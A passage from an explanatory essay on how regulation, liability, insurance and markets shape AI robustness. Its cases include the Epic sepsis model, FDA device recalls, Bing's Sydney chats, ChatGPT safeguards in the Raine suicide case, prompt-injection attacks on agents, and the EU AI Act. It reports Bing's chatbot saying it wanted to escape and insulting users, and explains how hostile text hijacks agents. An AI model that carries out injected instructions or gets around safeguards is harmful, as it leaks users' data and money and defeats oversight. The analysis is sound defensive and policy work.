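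Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so Epic's objection can't explain why the researchers measured a much lower AUC than the company had reported.

A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from hospitals' billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. An alarm is of little use once a doctor has noticed the problem, though Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong by its own definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction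 tool less accurate than claimed*.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor was worried. In a later study, researchers gave it only data from before doctors had ordered tests or treatment, and it did no better than chance (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). An alarm matters most for patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, and those patients were the unusual inputs for this model.

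The COVID-19 pandemic also brought a sudden distribution shift. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the change in patients as a possible cause, but notes that even correct alerts are disruptive when staff are overwhelmed.

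Hospitals had little chance of spotting the weakness before they installed the model. Nurses notice false alarms, but counting missed cases requires reviewing tens of thousands of records, and many hospitals lack the staff for that. A hospital is also unlikely to replace its entire record-keeping system because of one bad alarm. Nurses and patients therefore bore most of the harm, and Epic faced little market pressure.

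### What Epic changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the release to November 2022. Epic had started four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's publication can't have prompted the work. The company may have known about the problem from its customers. The bad publicity that followed the study, including an investigation by the medical news site STAT, may still have influenced what Epic changed.

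The new version uses an international definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it, a major shift according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. This adds the hospital's patients and practices to the training distribution, but also gives the hospital more of the work.

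In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first trained it on its own records. The table shows the results when the researchers set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model could score.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no reliable score |
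|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version was better than version 1, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, at all four places. But the thresholds differ so much that a hospital using another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most cases. The model also can't give a reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count. Including the patients who developed sepsis in that hour lowers the share it caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

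A model with a high AUC can also produce many false alerts. Researchers usually calculate AUC from each patient's highest score during the stay, but nurses have to respond to each alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 study of version 2, reports an AUC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

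Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. No regulator has made hospitals replace the old model, whereas Tesla had to correct its driver-assistance software across its fleet after regulators pushed it into a recall.

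### Recalls of AI devices

IDx-DR and the Epic model are only two products, and IDx-DR is not typical of regulated ones. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is similar enough to one already on sale. This does not require a new trial on patients, so the FDA can clear a device that no one has tested in a clinic.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 to examine whether such devices fail more often. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

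Clinical validation means evidence from patients or their records that the device works. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after the researchers adjusted for the type of maker, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no reported validation, compared with 78% of those from established publicly traded companies and 97% of those from smaller publicly traded ones.

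Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They had about one recall for every three devices, compared with one for every 30 from other makers. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products faster, which would fit Askell and colleagues' argument that competition leads firms to cut safety work. Lee's team calls for trials before sale, or for clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies further evidence. One member of the team, Tinglong Dai, disclosed unpaid research with IDx-DR's maker, which has already done such trials and might benefit if its rivals had to do them too.

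However, the number of recalls also depends on how many faults people detect. Suppose two devices each misread one scan in 10,000. If hospitals use the first on a million scans a year, it will fail about 100 times a year, and somebody will probably notice. If they use the second on 5,000 scans a year, it will fail once every two years on average, and the maker may never hear of it. Public companies accounted for almost 99% of the recalled units, so they probably sell more of each device, and the researchers did not adjust for sales. Larger firms may also have better systems for collecting complaints. Some of the tenfold difference therefore probably comes from detection, though nobody knows how much.

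The link with missing validation is more convincing, because it is harder to see why hospitals would notice more faults in untested devices. The link could still arise if firms that skip trials are careless in other ways. The researchers relied on public summaries, which may omit tests that a firm did carry out, and they excluded software corrections that the maker did not label as recalls. Few of the recall categories show whether an unusual input caused the failure. The study covers only products that the FDA had cleared, so the Epic model would not have counted as a recalled device however many cases it missed.

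### US rules in late 2026

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Such software can therefore reach hospitals without authorisation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so IDx-DR would still need authorisation. Other software can qualify if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A busy nurse probably cannot do that with a score from a proprietary formula.

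The FDA interpreted the exemption fairly narrowly in 2022, and critics, including a senior senator, argued that the agency had gone beyond the law. On January 6, 2026, it issued more lenient guidance. It now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate", which leaves firms some room to decide what qualifies.

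The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). On the same day, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*). A sepsis alarm may still count as a device, because software for urgent decisions can bring FDA oversight (JD Supra, *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*). But overall, the new policy puts less pressure on makers of decision-support software to test it at new hospitals, which leaves the hospitals to run those tests themselves or go without them.

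For devices that do need authorisation, the FDA has made updates easier while still requiring tests. At the end of 2024 it finalised guidance intended to simplify the approval of AI devices, TechTarget reports. A maker can now submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might let an eye-screening device work with a second camera once it had reached a set sensitivity on 200 patients. This could shorten a firm's wait by most of a year, as IDx-DR's 269-day wait suggests. Hospitals would get corrections sooner, but the FDA would no longer check the results before release. The rule for eye-screening software has not changed and still requires makers to measure differences between operators and cameras.

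The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots that advise patients. In a discussion paper published on August 18, the agency asked how makers should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under this proposal, IDx-DR would need strong evidence because no doctor checks its pictures. A sepsis alarm acts less independently, but its errors can be deadly, so the evidence it needed would depend on how much weight the agency gave to the staff who receive the alerts.

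Industry supports the general approach, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

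## Chatbots and agents: odd conversations and hostile text

The FDA is still deciding what makers of medical chatbots must prove, but general-purpose chatbots reached the American public without having to pass any official test. Their developers released them while they still failed on some unusual inputs, watched how people used them, and fixed them. This approach is more tempting with a chatbot than with an aircraft, because the developer can change a chatbot for every user within hours and most bad replies do little harm. But a bad reply can be dangerous if the user is in crisis, and a mistake can be expensive if the system is an agent that can send email or spend money.

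### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, for a limited group of users at first. It ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Within days, it was giving bizarre replies to people who chatted with it at length. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes the chatbot's conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved Roose.

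A long conversation can become an unusual input because the chatbot's own replies are part of it. For each reply, Bing's model received Microsoft's standing instructions, search results, the recent conversation and the user's latest message, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). If the instructions and search results take up 2,000 words and each exchange adds 200, the conversation makes up a third of the input after five exchanges and three-quarters after 30. An odd reply becomes part of the text the model has to continue, which makes another odd reply more likely.

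In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to copy the user's tone, so an angry user might get angry replies. Microsoft added that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. In the same week, 71% of users gave Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, a figure that a fault confined to a few long chats could hardly have changed.

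Microsoft had tested the system for months. Its staff and OpenAI's began trying to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and a separate team later attacked the Bing chatbot. Microsoft also had a language model play the user in simulated conversations. Its experts wrote templates for these conversations based on the kinds of harmful content they wanted to measure. Like Waymo's simulator, this method is good at finding more cases of a danger that people have already anticipated.

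Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft may have had a warning before the launch. On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks earlier, a user in India complained on the company's support forum about insulting messages from a chatbot named Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the messages were genuine, though Microsoft has acknowledged that it began testing a chatbot with that name in India in late 2020. A firm that relies on users to find faults has to make sure their complaints reach its engineers, but the support representative who answered this one seems not to have known what the user was talking about.

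On February 17, the day after Roose published his conversation, Microsoft limited chats to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. The company explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The cap narrowed the chatbot's operating domain and was easy to build and enforce. But many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began to loosen the limit within days, as it announced in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*.

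| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| About February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The last two rows come from Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). Microsoft could lengthen chats partly because it had improved the system. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes mixed up its own answers, search results and users' questions, and Microsoft added tags to show which was which. By September, according to OnMSFT, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin was saying that "nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mainly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new chat.

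The episode embarrassed Microsoft and annoyed users for a few weeks, but it also revealed a fault that months of testing had missed. A firm that considers only the harm to itself might reasonably conclude that it should release early and repair later. Microsoft had fared worse with Tay, a chatbot it had to withdraw soon after its release in 2016 because the bot was posting racist messages. In both cases, the public saw the failure at once and blamed Microsoft, which gave the company strong reason to act quickly. Failures in private conversations may stay hidden for much longer.

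### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued the company on August 26 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI published a post about its safeguards the same day. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's admission that in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, OpenAI said, a chatbot may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

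People in distress may be especially likely to have such long conversations, so the safeguard can weaken for the users who most need it. Testing with a single alarming message would not reveal this, because the model could pass every time and still fail after several hundred messages.

The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. They also argue that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have done the same in conversations about self-harm. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a similar argument about Autopilot, pointing to a restriction that Tesla could have built and any juror could understand. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both counts could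 be accurate, since a safeguard can work many times in a conversation and fail later.

OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the lawsuit and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. In October 2025, it estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would interrupt about eight million people a week.

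OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes made in May 2026. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when a later request looks harmless by itself. Because such signs can also be spread over several conversations, another model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations if there is a serious concern. OpenAI keeps these notes only for a limited time.

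In OpenAI's tests, the safe-response score rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in conversations about harming others. OpenAI did not give the scores. Because a score can't exceed 100%, the earlier one for suicide and self-harm was at most 67% if it grew by half, or at most 50% if OpenAI meant percentage points. Both limits are far below the reliability of more than 95% in long conversations that OpenAI had reported the previous October. The two sets of tests probably differ, and OpenAI designed the later ones to be difficult, but a buyer or parent who knew only the October figure would still have had too much confidence in the product.

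The changes seem to have had little effect on ordinary performance. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. However, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT needlessly wary of someone. Users also lose some privacy when a company keeps notes on their worst moments.

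It is hard to tell how much of this work the lawsuit caused. OpenAI says it has worked with mental health experts for more than two years, which would mean it began well before the suit. But it published its admission on the day the Raines sued, and the parental controls followed quickly, so the case probably at least sped up the work.

### Where the lawsuits stand

OpenAI made these changes before any court had ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective, and the courts have moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 12 lawsuits, including the Raines', be coordinated in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), and paused them all until the court system assigned a judge to run the joint proceeding. OpenAI supported the coordination. Adam's father and one other plaintiff opposed it, perhaps because plaintiffs with older cases had the most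 to lose from a delay.

Coordination also helps plaintiffs. The cases concern the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The plaintiffs can therefore share the work of obtaining and analysing the company's records, which few individuals could afford alone. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

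The plaintiffs still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT was a cause of the harm, which is difficult because a suicide rarely has only one cause. State governments are suing on different grounds. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They mainly allege that the company promised safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. They also object to how it collects children's data. In a case about misleading claims, a state generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, so OpenAI could lose even where an individual plaintiff would have failed.

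This gives the company a reason to make ChatGPT safer but also to say less about safety. The states can use confident statements as evidence of deception, and the private plaintiffs can use admissions, such as the one in August 2025, as evidence that OpenAI knew of the defect. The state suits also cover agents, citing OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that acted against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim over how the company tested its agents.

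### Why agents are exposed to hostile text

Bing's chatbot had trouble distinguishing its own words from those of its users and of websites. In an agent, the same weakness lets strangers take control. An agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from people its user doesn't know, and one that books travel has to read web pages that anyone could have written. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one long input. Developers train it to follow only the user, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will. If the stranger's text contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

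Ordinary programs largely avoid the problem by keeping commands separate from data. For example, typing a request to delete a file into a spreadsheet cell doesn't delete the file. Language models are useful because they can respond to any wording, but this also makes it hard to reliably separate instructions to follow from text to process.

The possible harm depends on what the agent can do. A hijacked program that only summarises web pages may produce a bad summary, while one with access to email and a bank account could leak files or send money. Firms can therefore reduce the harm without making the model more robust, by giving the agent fewer powers or having it ask for permission. When Anthropic first offered an agent inside the Chrome browser in August 2025, it limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers, kept the agent off financial websites and had it ask before making a purchase. In the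 company's own tests, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The agent was still not very robust, and Anthropic released it partly to learn what real attacks looked like.

Some developers now publish such scores when they release a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported how the model did against a set of strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time when testers made ten, and 63% of the time when they made 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack however often the testers tried. Even so, publishing only the single-attempt figure would make an agent look much safer than it is against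 an attacker who can keep trying.

Business customers have more reason than most consumers to care about these scores, because they pay for the damage themselves and often employ security staff. Suppose a company's agent reads a million messages a year, 100 of them contain an attack, and each successful attack costs $20,000. Switching from a model that fails against 4.7% of attacks to one that fails against 1% would save about $74,000 a year. A customer who knew these numbers would pay extra for the better model.

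Few customers can judge how well a model will protect them from attacks. A company may not find out how many of its messages contain attacks, and developers choose their own tests, so two firms' scores often can't be compared. There is little public evidence that buyers choose between models on this basis. They may instead avoid the whole category of product. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Such advice hurts every developer about equally, including those with the best safeguards, so it rewards robustness less than a fair comparison would. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like fraud, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

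### What a filter costs

Firms also have to deal with hostile text from their own users, some of whom try to trick a model into helping with something dangerous. Many developers use filters against this, and Anthropic has measured the drawbacks of its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at the company described two filters, one that checks what a user sends and one that checks what the model writes back. They trained the filters on artificial examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

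The filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version of the filters had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to reasonably sell it.

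The company reported using much less computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new system first runs a very light check on every exchange, using signals from inside the model. A filter that needs more computation then examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. For example, if the first check adds 0.5% to the computation for a reply, and 5% of replies go on to a filter that adds 10%, the average increase is 1%.

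| | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Wrong refusals per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |

The 2026 rate of wrong refusals is a twentieth of the 1% assumed for the detector in the earlier example. Better methods also reduced the drawbacks of protecting image classifiers. A firm that rejected such filters in 2025 because of their drawbacks would have had to reconsider within a year.

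Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they apply to a narrow set of subjects, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary customers rarely ask about anything close to these. Computer crime is harder to filter, because a security engineer who wants to repair a flaw may ask the same question as a criminal who wants to exploit it. A filter for it would have to refuse more honest customers or let more criminals through.

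### A release that waited for its filters

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It is unusual for a developer to delay revenue because a product isn't robust enough. Customers can still use Anthropic's existing models, so the company loses only the extra profit the new ones would have brought in.

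That could still be far more than the cost of running the filters. Suppose a new model would add $200 million a month to the company's profit. A three-month delay would cost $600 million, and more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. If extra engineers could finish the filters a month sooner, Anthropic would gain by hiring them for anything less than $200 million. Before the pause, better filters would mainly have prevented harm to other people, but now they would also let the company sell its product sooner.

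This is close to the rule Critch had in mind, under which a firm releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano's objection applies too, because Anthropic chooses the level itself. If a competitor released a similar model first, Anthropic would be under pressure to decide that its filters were good enough. Waymo, by contrast, can't decide on its own to reopen California's freeways to its cars.

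### Counting research papers

Spending on robustness would be better evidence of what firms care about than announcements, but developers don't publish it in any detail. Researchers have counted papers instead. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten were about robustness, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback, and 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model.

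The three companies have probably done more work on this subject than their ten papers in two and a half years suggest. That number seems low, since all three have commercial reasons to study it. A company that explains how it stops attacks may help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished. Rivals could also copy a published method that makes a product more useful. And some staff don't want to spend weeks writing a paper about something that already works.

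The count also depends on how the researchers sorted the papers, because they put each one in a single category even if it fitted several. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, as Bing's did, but a paper about such training would normally count under human feedback. The researchers also left out anything that companies published other than as papers. OpenAI announced its changes for long conversations in a post on its website, so a count like this one would miss them.

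*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five large AI companies and 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as training models to behave well and testing them, and paid less attention to what happens once people use the products. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, invented facts, or use in medicine and finance.

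This seems to fit Critch's expectation that firms do their robustness work before release. But Microsoft tested Bing for months and still missed the long chats, so extensive early work doesn't ensure that the right inputs are covered. Failures in long conversations are easiest to study in records of real conversations, which the companies hold and outsiders can't see. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish what they find in these records, because it could put off customers or attract regulators. Disclosing the records might also expose a company to lawsuits, so Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for firms that open their data to researchers.

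Universities did hardly better, with 6% of their papers on the same high-stakes topics. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because academics have no product to protect. Lack of access to data may explain much of the gap in their research. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the long documents that developers publish with new models, so their count misses many of the tests against hostile text that Anthropic and others report there.

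### Insurers

An insurer that pays for a firm's mistakes has a reason to care how robust the firm's products are, but so far many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

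Insurers have little experience on which to base prices, and they worry that many customers could make claims at once. If 10,000 businesses use agents built on the same model, one newly discovered attack may work on all of them in the same week. An insurer can survive 10,000 independent risks because only a few go wrong in any year, but these claims could arrive together, like the requests that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the power cut.

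An insurance exclusion makes a firm pay for more of the harm it causes, so in principle the firm should invest more in robustness. The effect is strongest for a firm that has enough money to pay. A start-up with $2 million that causes $10 million of harm can lose at most $2 million, with or without the exclusion, and without insurance its victims may get even less.

Some insurers do offer cover, but only if someone tests the system first. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold a policy designed by the start-up Armilla. Armilla assesses a customer's AI system, and the policy pays out if the system later performs well below the measured level, for instance if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties insurance for agents to a standard that includes repeated tests against attacks.

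Suppose one agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim and a more robust one has a 1% chance. The expected claims are $100,000 and $50,000 a year. If the insurer can tell the two apart and prices accordingly, the more robust agent saves its owner $50,000 a year in premiums, which may cover the cost of making it robust. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it will charge both about $75,000, and the more careful firm gets no discount for its extra work. To tell them apart, the insurer needs tests that find rare failures. An average score over 1,000 ordinary questions would have revealed very little about how Bing's chatbot or ChatGPT behaved in long chats.

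There is little public evidence that either approach has changed how firms build their products. The largest developers may be little affected, because the available insurance is too small for them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims. A company that pays its own claims already has whatever incentive legal liability creates to prevent harm.

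Insurers could have more influence over small firms that build agents on other companies' models. Business customers often require a supplier to have insurance before they sign a contract. If small firms can get cover only by passing a test against hostile text, a firm that fails would lose those sales, much as an eye-screening device without FDA authorisation is kept out of clinics. But customers can drop the requirement at any time, and may well do so if an uninsured agent is cheaper.

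## European Union law: robustness duties and who must prove a defect

Two laws give firms that sell in the European Union reasons to make AI robust. The AI Act requires some of them to do so before they sell a system, and the new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to win compensation. Neither had much direct force in early December 2026, because lawmakers had postponed the AI Act's robustness duties until late 2027 or 2028, and the directive covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

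### What the AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also withstand attempts to manipulate them, for example with adversarial inputs or corrupted training data. A firm may make a system robust through backup or fail-safe plans as well as by improving the model.

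*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act separates chance failures from attacks. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and its pictures confuse a diagnostic program, that is a matter of robustness. If someone tricks a language model into ignoring its safeguards, that is closer to cybersecurity. But the Act does not define robustness or explain what consistent performance over a lifecycle means. It also regulates whole systems, whereas researchers mostly measure the robustness of models, so a firm may not find a suitable test in the research literature.

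Article 15 sets no numerical limit like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A firm has to decide what level of robustness is "appropriate", at least until someone issues a standard.

In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the Commission accepted, much as Critch does, that a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". It still wanted the duty in law so that substandard firms would have to improve.

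### Which systems count, and who checks them

The Act treats AI in products such as medical devices and toys as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to check the product. It also treats AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk, unless the system poses no significant risk. An eye-screening device like IDx-DR would be high-risk, and a sepsis alarm probably would be too. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it sometimes gives dangerous replies. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

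Article 43 determines who checks a system before sale. For a medical device, the outside body that already examines the device also examines its AI. For most sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the firm assesses its own system. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same only if they have fully applied approved technical standards. Otherwise, they need an outside body. If those standards are not ready when the duties begin, all makers of biometric systems will need an outside body.

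A firm that assesses itself still has to prepare evidence before sale, but nobody outside the firm has to accept it. An authority may examine the evidence later, perhaps after an accident, and can fine a large firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This puts much less pressure on a firm than aviation rules do, because those require proof before use.

### Later dates and missing standards

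In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for sensitive uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will begin on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

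Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt from the duties unless their makers significantly change the design. The Omnibus clarifies that one sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. A firm could therefore sell one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies to private customers for years. It would also have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the software more robust.

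The EU relies on technical standards to define "appropriate" in terms a firm can test. If a firm follows a Commission-approved standard, authorities presume that its system complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish by August 2025, but they told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. In October 2025, they decided to skip the final vote on a draft if an earlier consultation had gone well, and to leave any remaining comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

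Even so, several standards may not be ready until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then has to review each standard before that standard gives firms any legal protection. A 2026 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a published standard on quality management, which concerns how a firm organises its work. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness were still in development.

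### Whether vague duties buy paperwork

A firm preparing for the Act can thus follow a published standard for its procedures, but not one for how well its system should cope with a blurred photograph. Critics in industry argue that such duties produce more paperwork than robustness. An inspector can easily see that a risk assessment is missing, but will find it much harder to judge whether another €1 million of tests on rare inputs would bring an inadequate system up to an appropriate level. A cautious firm will complete the paperwork first and, if its budget is small, may have little left for the tests. CADE reports that some governments made a related argument for freezing parts of the Act, saying that companies can't comply without clear technical benchmarks.

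The argument is plausible, but paperwork can also lead to better products. An engineer who has to write down how a system might fail may discover that nobody has tested it in poor light. Precise thresholds may lead firms to train their systems only to pass the test. A regulator can also set targets for one kind of product at a time, much as the FDA discussed numerical targets with the maker of IDx-DR before its trial.

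Firms' most visible response ahead of the rules has been to ask for more time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter deals with severe risks such as help with making weapons, so signing it is weak evidence that a firm's model handles unusual inputs well in ordinary use. Makers of high-risk systems don't have to publish their tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have begun to test more widely.

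### Software as a product

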